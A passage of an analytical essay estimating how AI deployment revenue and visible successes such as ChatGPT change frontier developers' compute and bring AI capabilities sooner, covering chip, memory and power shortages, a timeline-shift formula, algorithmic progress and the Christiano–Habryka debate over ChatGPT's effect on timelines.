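| Frontier developers' share of world compute | Extra compute they get, short run (*S* = 0.2) | Extra compute they get, after new plants open (*S* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.83% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 0.58% | 0.83% |
| 80% | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| 100% | 0.17% | 0.67% |

Epoch AI estimates the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. In the 20 percent row, frontier developers get 0.83 percent more compute in the short run, even though the world's compute grows by only 0.03 percent. For the health programmes, that would mean a shift of about five hours rather than one. More spending adds little to the world's compute because chips are scarce, but this doesn't show that it adds little to the compute used for frontier AI.

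The table assumes that other users readily buy less when prices rise. CNAS notes that long-term contracts often reserve the production of memory and logic wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips), so extra capacity is "unavailable at any price". If other users' elasticity of demand is 0.2 instead of 1, the 0.83 percent falls to 0.64 percent. If all of them have signed fixed contracts for the year, frontier developers can't take any of their supply until those contracts end.

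Still, the leading developers seem to be taking a larger share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's total tripled. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose around 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. Since xAI also trains frontier models, the deal moved computing power from one frontier developer to another without adding to the total. It could still speed up the race if Anthropic makes better use of the chips than xAI would have, and Anthropic's willingness to pay so much suggests that it expects to.

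Gaining compute by outbidding others gets harder as their share shrinks. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and increase theirs 33 percent faster than the world as a whole. After five years they have about 80 percent, and 1 percent more spending would then bring them only 0.33 percent more compute in the short run.

### Customers and research compete for the same chips

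A company often uses the same chips for research and for serving customers. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spends about four times as much on research computing as on serving customers. At this ratio, if Anthropic had to take chips from research to handle 10 percent more customer use, research would lose only about 2.5 percent of its compute.

Google's compute is harder to divide. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside companies' work and business customers' use of Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, accounts for slightly less than half of the total, including the compute that runs its models for customers. Neither company's figures separate the final training of a model from the many experiments that lead up to it.

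According to CNAS, a developer short of compute can limit customers' use, raise prices, do less research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. In the spring of 2026, companies visibly rationed customers' use. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million developers a week.

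Research at OpenAI doesn't appear to have been short of compute to the same degree. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month by October. Shortages in research are harder to see, though, because subscribers complain publicly when their limits shrink, while outsiders don't hear about experiments that researchers never ran. If developers do protect research from shortages, a new hospital customer mostly displaces other customers, such as people making videos, and takes fewer than the example's 250 chips away from research.

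### Slower research now, faster research later

Suppose research does lose 250 chips to the hospitals for two years, until new plants end the shortage. That is a loss of 500 chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. Suppose also that fixed contracts keep the developer from spending the hospitals' money on extra compute during those two years. Afterward, suppose it spends the money in the same proportions as Anthropic, with four dollars on research computing for every dollar on serving customers. The revenue from the hospitals' 1,000 chips would then pay for 4,000 research chips, which would make up for the loss in six or seven weeks.

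The figure of 4,000 extra chips is probably far too high, since a rich developer would have bought many of them anyway. If only a tenth are extra, research would take fifteen months to catch up. Either way, the programme could delay a model due in 2027 and bring forward one due in 2030.

Deployment might also affect how many plants chipmakers build. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI is real. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off a rush for AI chips. CNAS traces this caution to earlier busts, which cut the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three.

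TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, when others would pay more. Hospitals and ministries that sign long contracts for AI could therefore matter more to chipmakers than their spending suggests, because the contracts are evidence that demand will last. This is speculative, and TSMC is unlikely to build a plant because of one health programme. But if many such contracts led it to build earlier, *S* would in effect be higher.

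A plant also outlasts the boom that led to it. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026), Howell warns that the current memory shortage may end in overcapacity. Overcapacity would hurt memory makers but give frontier developers cheap memory for years.

### What is in short supply

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which quickly supplies them with data. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. The finished chips need a data centre with enough electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps, so spending more on the others does little to increase it.

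The main bottleneck in expanding computing power keeps changing. Packaging was the main limit on chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, though many companies in 2024 and 2025 were more worried about power for their data centres. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit by late 2025, and in May 2026 CNAS listed advanced logic alongside it. In October 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) still treated memory as the bottleneck in its estimate of how much AI hardware companies could produce.

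Until recently, AI companies could often get around a shortage by outbidding other industries. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025, which left plenty to take from phone makers. But they already used over 90 percent of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Memory makers can switch factory space from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, but a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers.

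This has hurt phone and computer makers. CNAS reports that some prices for ordinary working memory rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and that analysts expected the smartphone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026. AI now accounts for most of the demand for this type of memory, so AI companies have less left to take from other buyers. The most advanced logic chips have also become scarce. Nvidia's and Google's newest chips depend on the same TSMC production lines, and TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

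Supply can still respond a little. TSMC has run some lines above their planned capacity by delaying maintenance, and Meta plans to use some older data centres for longer. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, describes orders moving to other chip factories and to outside packaging and testing companies. Responses like these justify setting *S* at 0.2 rather than 0 in the short run.

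Power is a separate problem, because a company can buy a chip long before it can get a grid connection. In *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of its World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA says in the Outlook that grid delays and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment are slowing growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and companies won't build all of them.

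Power shortages can prolong chip shortages. CNAS points out that companies that expect to be short of electricity order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Late data centres also delay spending, though Microsoft's $5 billion cut was only about 3 percent of its 2026 forecast.

### Fast growth and shortage at the same time

The world's AI compute is nevertheless growing very quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth in 2023 was unusual because companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT, so the slowdown may not mean that chipmakers are reaching their limits. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this is not statistically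 significant.

Individual suppliers have grown faster. Google's own AI chips, which Broadcom ships, added twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from a better design. At least some of those chips may have used factory capacity that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia or another company.

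None of this growth contradicts the shortage, since compute could grow 2.5-fold a year with or without an extra dollar.

The number of chips also understates how much work they can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li found that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips, and newer hardware is much better at both. A hospital's new agents may therefore need fewer chips each year, leaving more for research.

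Demand seems to be growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the capacity to serve a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text models process grows about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it doesn't account for changes in the size of the models people use. Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. A shortage would also give developers more reason to find efficient ways of running models, which could free up chips for research.

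### How long the shortages will last

A new factory for advanced logic chips takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Wei told investors in April 2026 that supply wouldn't meet demand until 2027. That may be optimistic for the newest chips, since customers have booked TSMC's most advanced production lines through 2028.

Memory could take longer. New memory plants also need years, and the chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the three big producers, has said the shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers benefit if customers believe this, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Packaging has expanded faster. It was the main limit in 2023 and again in late 2024, but CNAS cites an assessment from May 2026 that it was "tight but easing". Chen reported in July that it was still tight.

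The IEA lists power delays without saying when they will end. The delays vary by location, so a company that can't get a power connection in Northern Virginia may find one elsewhere.

*Ways to think about token pricing* is more optimistic, calling the present situation "transitory". It attributes the squeeze in the first half of 2026 to sudden demand from one use, software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of spending on data centres to relieve it. Some of that money will go into higher prices, as Microsoft's $25 billion did, but high prices also give chipmakers a reason to add capacity, and the memory industry's history suggests that they will eventually add too much.

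The claim that extra spending can't buy much extra compute probably holds worldwide until about 2027 for logic chips, and perhaps until 2030 for memory. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now will still be paying after much of the shortage has ended.

The argument is weaker for frontier developers because of timing. A shortage would hold them back most if they already used nearly all of the world's compute, and in Epoch AI's illustration they don't get close to that until around 2030. By then the plants chipmakers are building now should be open. Unless demand has outgrown those plants too, an extra 1 percent of spending would buy them about 0.7 percent more compute, a little less than the 0.83 percent it could buy today.

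## How much sooner extra computing power brings new capabilities

If frontier developers get 2 percent more compute, they reach each new capability sooner by roughly the time they would otherwise have needed to add that 2 percent. Compute is growing so fast that this is only about a week. Better algorithms complicate the estimate, because they now contribute more to progress than extra chips do, and researchers may need compute to find them.

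### Turning a percentage into days

Suppose compute grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. Now suppose something raises it by a share *x*, today and at every later date. Compute then reaches any given level earlier, and the time saved is the time that normal growth takes to multiply compute by 1 + *x*:

timeline shift = ln(1 + *x*) / *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year, so *g* is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Each extra percent of compute then brings new capabilities about four days sooner.

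The four big technology companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. Another $1 billion a year, growing in line with the rest, would raise that spending by 0.14 percent and bring new capabilities about 13 hours sooner. This is an upper limit if companies spend the extra money the way they spend the rest, because it assumes that the whole $1 billion is additional and that none of it goes into higher chip prices. If all of it went to Anthropic and OpenAI, it would raise their combined spending of roughly $130 billion by 0.8 percent. If their computing power rose by the same share, they would reach new capabilities about three days sooner.

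A 2 percent rise in compute gives about 8 days, and a 5 percent rise about 19.

In the invented example of the $100 million health programmes, compute rose by 0.03 percent through the revenue route. According to the formula, this brings new capabilities just under three hours sooner, close to the earlier answer of three and a half. The two answers are close partly by luck. The formula gives the same shift however far away a capability is, whereas the earlier calculation raised the pace of progress over 1,000 days and would have given twice the shift for a capability 2,000 days away.

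It also assumes that the extra share lasts. Suppose instead that chipmakers produce one extra batch, equal to 2 percent of this year's output. The industry makes that many chips in a week, so the batch puts it a week ahead. A year later, the industry is producing chips 2.5 times as fast, so the same batch puts it only three days ahead. After another year, the lead is about a day.

In a 2023 exchange about ChatGPT's effect on investment, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that 2 to 5 percent more total investment in AI could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. The formula gives a slightly higher range of 8 to 19 days, but it starts from extra compute, and 1 percent more spending buys somewhat less than 1 percent more compute. If it buys 0.7 percent more, the range becomes 6 to 14 days. Christiano also guessed that AGI would come less than a week sooner if investment rose for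 only one year, which fits the way the head start from a single batch of chips shrinks. He gave no calculation, so the agreement mostly confirms that the formula's answers are about the right size.

### Adding better algorithms

Developers also find ways to do more with the same chips. Researchers combine the two kinds of progress in "effective compute", the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

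If algorithms would improve at that pace no matter how much compute developers had, the timeline shift would shrink by two-thirds. The field would need less than three days to match the gain from 2 percent more compute, because progress would come from both better algorithms and growing compute, and the extra chips would add only to compute.

But if researchers need compute to test their ideas, extra chips also bring better algorithms. Let *s* be the share of the growth in effective compute that depends on growing compute, whether directly or through experiments. The formula becomes

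timeline shift = *s* × ln(1 + *x*) / *g*

where *g* is still the growth rate of compute alone. If all algorithmic progress depends on compute, *s* is 1 and the original answer returns. The field moves faster than it would on chips alone, but each extra chip also moves it further, and the two effects cancel.

| How much of progress depends on compute | $1 billion added to $730 billion | 2% more compute | 5% more compute |
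|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (algorithms improve independently) | 4 hours | 3 days | 7 days |
| 67% (half of algorithmic progress needs compute) | 9 hours | 5 days | 13 days |
| 90% | 12 hours | 7 days | 17 days |
| 100% (all algorithmic progress needs compute) | 13 hours | 8 days | 19 days |

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training,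 but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because the company had improved the later stage, reinforcement learning.

Chips still matter a lot, because even a modest final training run can come after a very large number of experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's accounts show that it spends about 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing for research and development.

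Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if experiments are the bottleneck. Let *A* be the efficiency of algorithms and *E* the compute that researchers use for experiments. In their model, *A* improves each year by an amount proportional to

*A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. When *E* grows exponentially, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. All progress then depends on compute, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of capabilities.

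They also tried a version that includes human researchers, using an estimate that labour makes up about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI. In this version, halving compute growth slowed capability growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, which corresponds to an *s* of 90 percent. Labour makes so little difference because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute.

The model forecasts the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software tasks, in hours of human work, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's spending forecasts implied that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. AI would reach one-month tasks in 2029 on the old trend, but in 2033 with the slowdown. At 80 percent reliability, the slowdown delays one-month tasks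 by seven years.

These delays are much longer than the shifts in the table because a slowdown changes the growth rate, so its effect accumulates every year. Extra investment could also raise the growth rate. If compute grew 2.55-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, developers would have 2 percent more of it after one year and about 10 percent more after five, which would put them 39 days ahead. A programme might have this kind of effect if it made investors more ambitious year after year, but not if it only added its own subscription fees.

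The evidence for the model is weaker than its forecasts suggest. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. As the model predicts, the time horizon rose at a similar rate in both families, about 0.45 percent for each 1 percent increase in compute, though the gains tapered slightly in the largest models. Because the test holds algorithms fixed, it can't show whether finding better ones takes more compute, as the model assumes.

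Barnett (2025) examined this question more directly in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute developers used to create each one. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Chips grew faster, at 2.5-fold annually, so such experiments should become easier to run over time. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This points to a lower *s*, although any estimate based on successful innovations could miss the compute used on failed ones.

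Compute can also matter without any new experiments, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large models. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains it studied to two changes that depend on scale. One was the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Developers would have gained much less from either change if they had stayed with small models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly finds that the largest improvements often depend on scale, though some techniques help even small models.

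This finding may apply less to current progress than to the past decade. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much over that time, so growing scale would account for only a small part of the measured gains.

Algorithmic progress probably depends partly, but not entirely, on computing power. Anthropic would be unlikely to spend so much on research computing if its algorithms improved just as fast without it, but researchers can also have good ideas without more chips. A value of *s* between two-thirds and 90 percent seems reasonable, which would mean that 2 percent more compute brings new capabilities five to seven days sooner.

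*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal to slow AI down, offers a rough check on the formula. It suggests that developers limit capabilities research to 15 percent of their compute. Its example of how a company might divide its compute today gives such research 64 percent. Under the original formula, cutting this share to 15 percent would cause a delay of about 1.6 years, or about one year if *s* is 63 percent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by roughly a year. Their estimate is rough and the 64 percent is only an illustration, but the formula at least gives a sensible answer for a change much larger than any health programme could cause.

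Days of effective compute could still differ from days of actual progress, partly because a change in compute may take time to have its effect. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithms to adjust to such a change within months, whereas Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that AI progress would slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth did. If Redwood is right, chips that a developer buys in 2026 may have much of their effect on the models of 2028 or 2029.

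Models can also get better at predicting text without becoming correspondingly more capable. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining results have improved four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025. The capabilities of OpenAI's models have not sped up to match.

### A small push on an exponential

Conjecture's post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even a small early advance can have large effects, because progress is exponential. Its graph shows two curves that start close together and move far apart, and the higher one reaches a "lethal" AGI significantly earlier.

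When two fields' computing power grows at the same rate, the gap in compute between them widens, but the time between them stays the same. Suppose one field starts with 100 units of effective compute and another with 102, and both grow 2.5-fold a year. The gap grows from 2 units to about 195 after five years, but the second field still reaches every level of compute 8 days before the first, including the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

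A lead in days stays constant even without steady exponential growth, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. Similarly, two trains that run at the same speed at each point on the line stay the same number of minutes apart, even if both go much faster on the final stretch. Conjecture notes that progress often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until a line of research runs out. If it runs out because the easy ideas are gone, the leading field slows down first, but its lead in days doesn't change.

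The lead in days can grow if the slowdown in compute growth has an outside cause, such as an electricity shortage that hits everyone on the same date. When compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, a field with 5 percent more compute is 44 days ahead instead of 19. Extra compute that lasts into a period of slow growth therefore gives a longer lead than the table shows.

Conjecture is right about early pushes in another sense, because a fixed sum of money is a larger share of spending in a smaller field. At 2.5-fold growth, adding $1 billion a year to annual spending of $730 billion saves 13 hours. Adding it to $73 billion would save more than 5 days, and adding it to $7.3 billion about 51 days. Someone who helped AI companies win their first large customers may therefore have sped up the race far more than someone who brings them the same revenue today. That revenue will matter even less in 2028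 if spending keeps growing.

### Faster now, slower later

Christiano replied to Conjecture that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He gave the earlier example of pass-through, in which making AI look a year more advanced today brings later milestones forward by only half a year, because the slower inputs speed up by less than a year.

Christiano thinks that time close to the arrival of dangerous AI is worth more than time now, because safety researchers can then study systems more like the ones they worry about. If a year then is worth twice as much as a year now, losing a year now and getting half a year back through a later slowdown breaks even. He thought faster progress was probably harmful by 2023, but less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the later slowdown.

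The time it takes to build a chip factory supports part of this argument. A surge of enthusiasm can raise chip orders in a week, but a new factory takes two to four years to build. Another commenter, from the research group AI Impacts, was more cautious. The group had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and found no sign that a large advance slowed the progress that followed. This work was preliminary and unpublished, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, so it is weak evidence.

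Christiano's one-half also shouldn't apply equally to everything deployment does. It describes what happens when AI *looks* better while slow inputs, such as compute, lag behind. A popular product that only shows people what existing models can do may lose half of its effect or more. The one-half fits less well for money that leads to a new chip factory, because that money speeds up the growth of compute.

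Deployment can also produce the opposite pattern, slowing progress now and speeding it up later. When the hospitals use 1,000 chips during a shortage, research loses some compute at first and gains more once new plants open. If later time is more valuable, this is a bad trade even when the two effects cancel out and the date of arrival stays the same.

### When AI systems do much of the research

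So far, AI progress has depended on people and chips. AI systems now also do a growing share of the research, so better AI could speed up the development of its successors.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October the company said its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google attributed the unusually strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major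 factor in recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so Google's progress might have slowed without AI's help. If so, AI could be a major factor in keeping the trend steady. The two accounts may also use different standards for what counts as a speed-up.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

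Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, but that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Work that AI can't yet do may be a bottleneck. METR's Thomas Kwa has analysed what happens when AI makes coding much faster but leaves other research work unchanged. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can at most double their output unless the other work also gets faster.

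If AI doubled the speed of progress, extra compute could become more or less valuable. If AI's help needed no additional chips, a smaller share of progress would depend on compute, and the timeline shift would fall by as much as half. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a developer with 2 percent more compute can run more of them, along with more experiments. As these systems replace human researchers, whose number doesn't rise automatically with the supply of chips, *s* should move closer to 100 percent.

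The formula stops working if AI research becomes a runaway process that keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen. In such a process, extra compute makes every remaining step faster, so the time saved depends on how much time is left. Suppose 2 percent more compute makes research 2 percent faster. A capability that was a year away would then arrive about a week sooner, and one three years away about three weeks sooner. Adding $1 billion to $730 billion would save about half a day for each remaining year.

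## How a visible success changes what investors and rivals do

Using an estimate such as half a day per extra $1 billion depends on knowing the amount of extra spending. That is reasonable for customers' payments, since a programme that pays a developer $10 million a year can't bring in much more than a few times that amount. But a product that surprises people can change what everyone else spends, including companies that had nothing to do with it.

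Suppose a company's board is considering a $10 billion data centre that will earn $30 billion if hospitals turn out to want AI and nothing if they don't. The board puts the chance that they will at 30 percent, so the expected earnings are $9 billion and the board doesn't build it. Then a small pilot project goes well, and the board raises its estimate to 35 percent. The expected earnings are now $10.5 billion, so the board goes ahead. A pilot that brought in perhaps $1 million has led to a $10 billion investment. A second, equally successful pilot doesn't add to that investment, because the board has already decided to build.

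Elasticities are of little use here because good news almost always has no effect on the board, but has an enormous effect at the point where the board changes its mind. An average over many pilots would therefore be wrong for every one of them. A pilot's effect depends on what the board believed beforehand and how close it was to that point.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on November 30, 2022. Programmers could already pay to use similar models, including one OpenAI had released only a few days before, but most people had never tried one. By January, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate by the bank UBS.

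A Reuters report from June 2026, carried by the Daily Sabah, describes how OpenAI came to release ChatGPT when it did. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with its next big model, GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready within two weeks.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, early in 2022 and held it back. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company feared starting an arms race and that "probably the world gained a few months". Semafor suggests that Claude might have caused the same sensation as ChatGPT if it had come out first. But if Reuters's sources are right, holding Claude back gained less time than Anthropic hoped, because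 a rumour about Claude was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red", Grant and Metz (2022) reported in *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business*. ChatGPT had no paying subscribers yet, but Google was alarmed that people might one day ask a chatbot instead of using its search engine. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, brought the company's founders back into discussions about AI, and by January 2023 Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year.

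Google had been slow to release a chatbot partly out of caution. John Hennessy, the chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, said the company didn't want a system that "says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things" (Fortune, 2023). In early February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, anyway, with an advert in which Bard got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 percent on February 8, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger also blamed a disappointing company event and fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft for the fall.

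The $100 billion was a drop in investors' valuation of Alphabet, not money for chips or researchers. But the public couldn't use Bard yet. Investors were revising their guesses about who would win a market that barely existed, and Google's managers had to decide how much to spend on it while their share price was falling.

### The argument over what ChatGPT did to timelines

In January 2023, Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on LessWrong. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI, and his post defends that work against the charge that it hastened dangerous systems by making AI more profitable. Commenters soon began arguing about how much ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, had sped up AI development.

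Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, began by estimating that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion in additional AI investment. When Christiano asked about the total, Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that about half of the total could vary from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well AI products did. By that estimate, $50–125 billion depended on product success, and ChatGPT accounted for 8 to 20 percent of it. This seemed modest to him for the biggest AI product in years.

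Christiano at first thought the estimate unreasonable, partly because he took it to be about investment in OpenAI alone. His deeper objection was that ChatGPT made such an impression because language models had become much better since 2020 and most people hadn't noticed. He argued that people would have noticed sooner or later anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it more sensible to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

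GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT increased investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect even without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT only made the increase start 15 weeks earlier. That adds about $2.9 billion in total, rather than $10 billion every year from then on.

Christiano also objected that this way of assigning credit would explain far too much, since the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders and the invention of the transformer could each be credited with billions in the same way. He later corrected himself, noting that when many independent causes push investment up or down, their variances add up, not their effects. If the total typically swings by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion. So other causes of similar size don't count against Habryka's estimate.

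After Habryka explained how broadly he was counting investment, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised the total by $10 billion, or 2 to 5 percent. He expected that increase to bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. Overall, he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka's answer was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as other AI money, because much more of it would go directly towards AGI. He had long guessed, with little confidence, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as one spent on AGI research.

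The two multipliers fit together in an example with invented shares. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary AI investment goes to AGI research and the rest to applications. If an application dollar counts as 1 and an AGI dollar as 10, the average dollar counts as 1.45. If half of the money that followed ChatGPT went to AGI research, the average dollar of that money counts as 5.5, about 3.8 times as much as the average ordinary dollar.

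Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives only 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and from his belief that the new investment would attract more. He worried less about timing than about Google and Microsoft both joining the race, which he expected to make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that big companies often welcome regulation that they can afford and smaller rivals can't.

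ChatGPT came out 15 weeks before GPT-4. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would mean that AGI arrives earlier by 7 to 27 percent of that head start, while Habryka's range would mean 54 to 108 percent. If GPT-4 would have drawn everyone's attention to AI anyway, Habryka's upper figure is hard to defend unless the earlier start also changed something lasting, such as which companies took part.

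Both of them were guessing, and the 2 to 5 percent depends heavily on the size of the total. Another participant thought $200–500 billion was too high, because spending that much would have meant hiring tens of thousands of people within a year, and suggested something like $50 billion for the major companies. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20 percent increase. If AI computing power grows sixfold a year, as it did in 2023, the timeline-shift formula implies that a lasting 20 percent increase shortens the timeline by about five weeks. But Habryka had checked his $10 billion against his guess at the total, so a smaller total would also make the $10 billion less plausible.

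### What investment did next

$10 billion looks small by 2026 standards. Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI, announced in January 2023, was alone worth about that much, according to press reports. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta rose from roughly $150 billion in 2022 to a planned total of about $730 billion in 2026. If ChatGPT is responsible for even 2 percent of that rise, it now adds more than $11 billion a year to their spending.

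But these figures can't show whether ChatGPT caused 2 percent, 50 percent or almost none of the boom. Microsoft and OpenAI had been discussing new funding before ChatGPT came out. Sales of AI chips jumped in 2023, as one would expect if ChatGPT set off the boom, but GPT-4 came out that March, so annual sales figures can't separate the effects of the two. The four companies' combined capital spending hardly changed in 2023, partly because Amazon was building fewer warehouses. The big increases came from 2024 on, after people had seen several generations of better models.

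Habryka can attribute this history to a shock, and Christiano can attribute it to a technology that was going to be very valuable whenever people noticed it. To decide between them, we would need to know what companies would have spent in 2024 and 2025 if the public had first met a good chatbot in March 2023. My guess would be no better than theirs, and the size of the boom doesn't help, because we would expect a boom under either account.

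### Whether Anthropic brought the release forward

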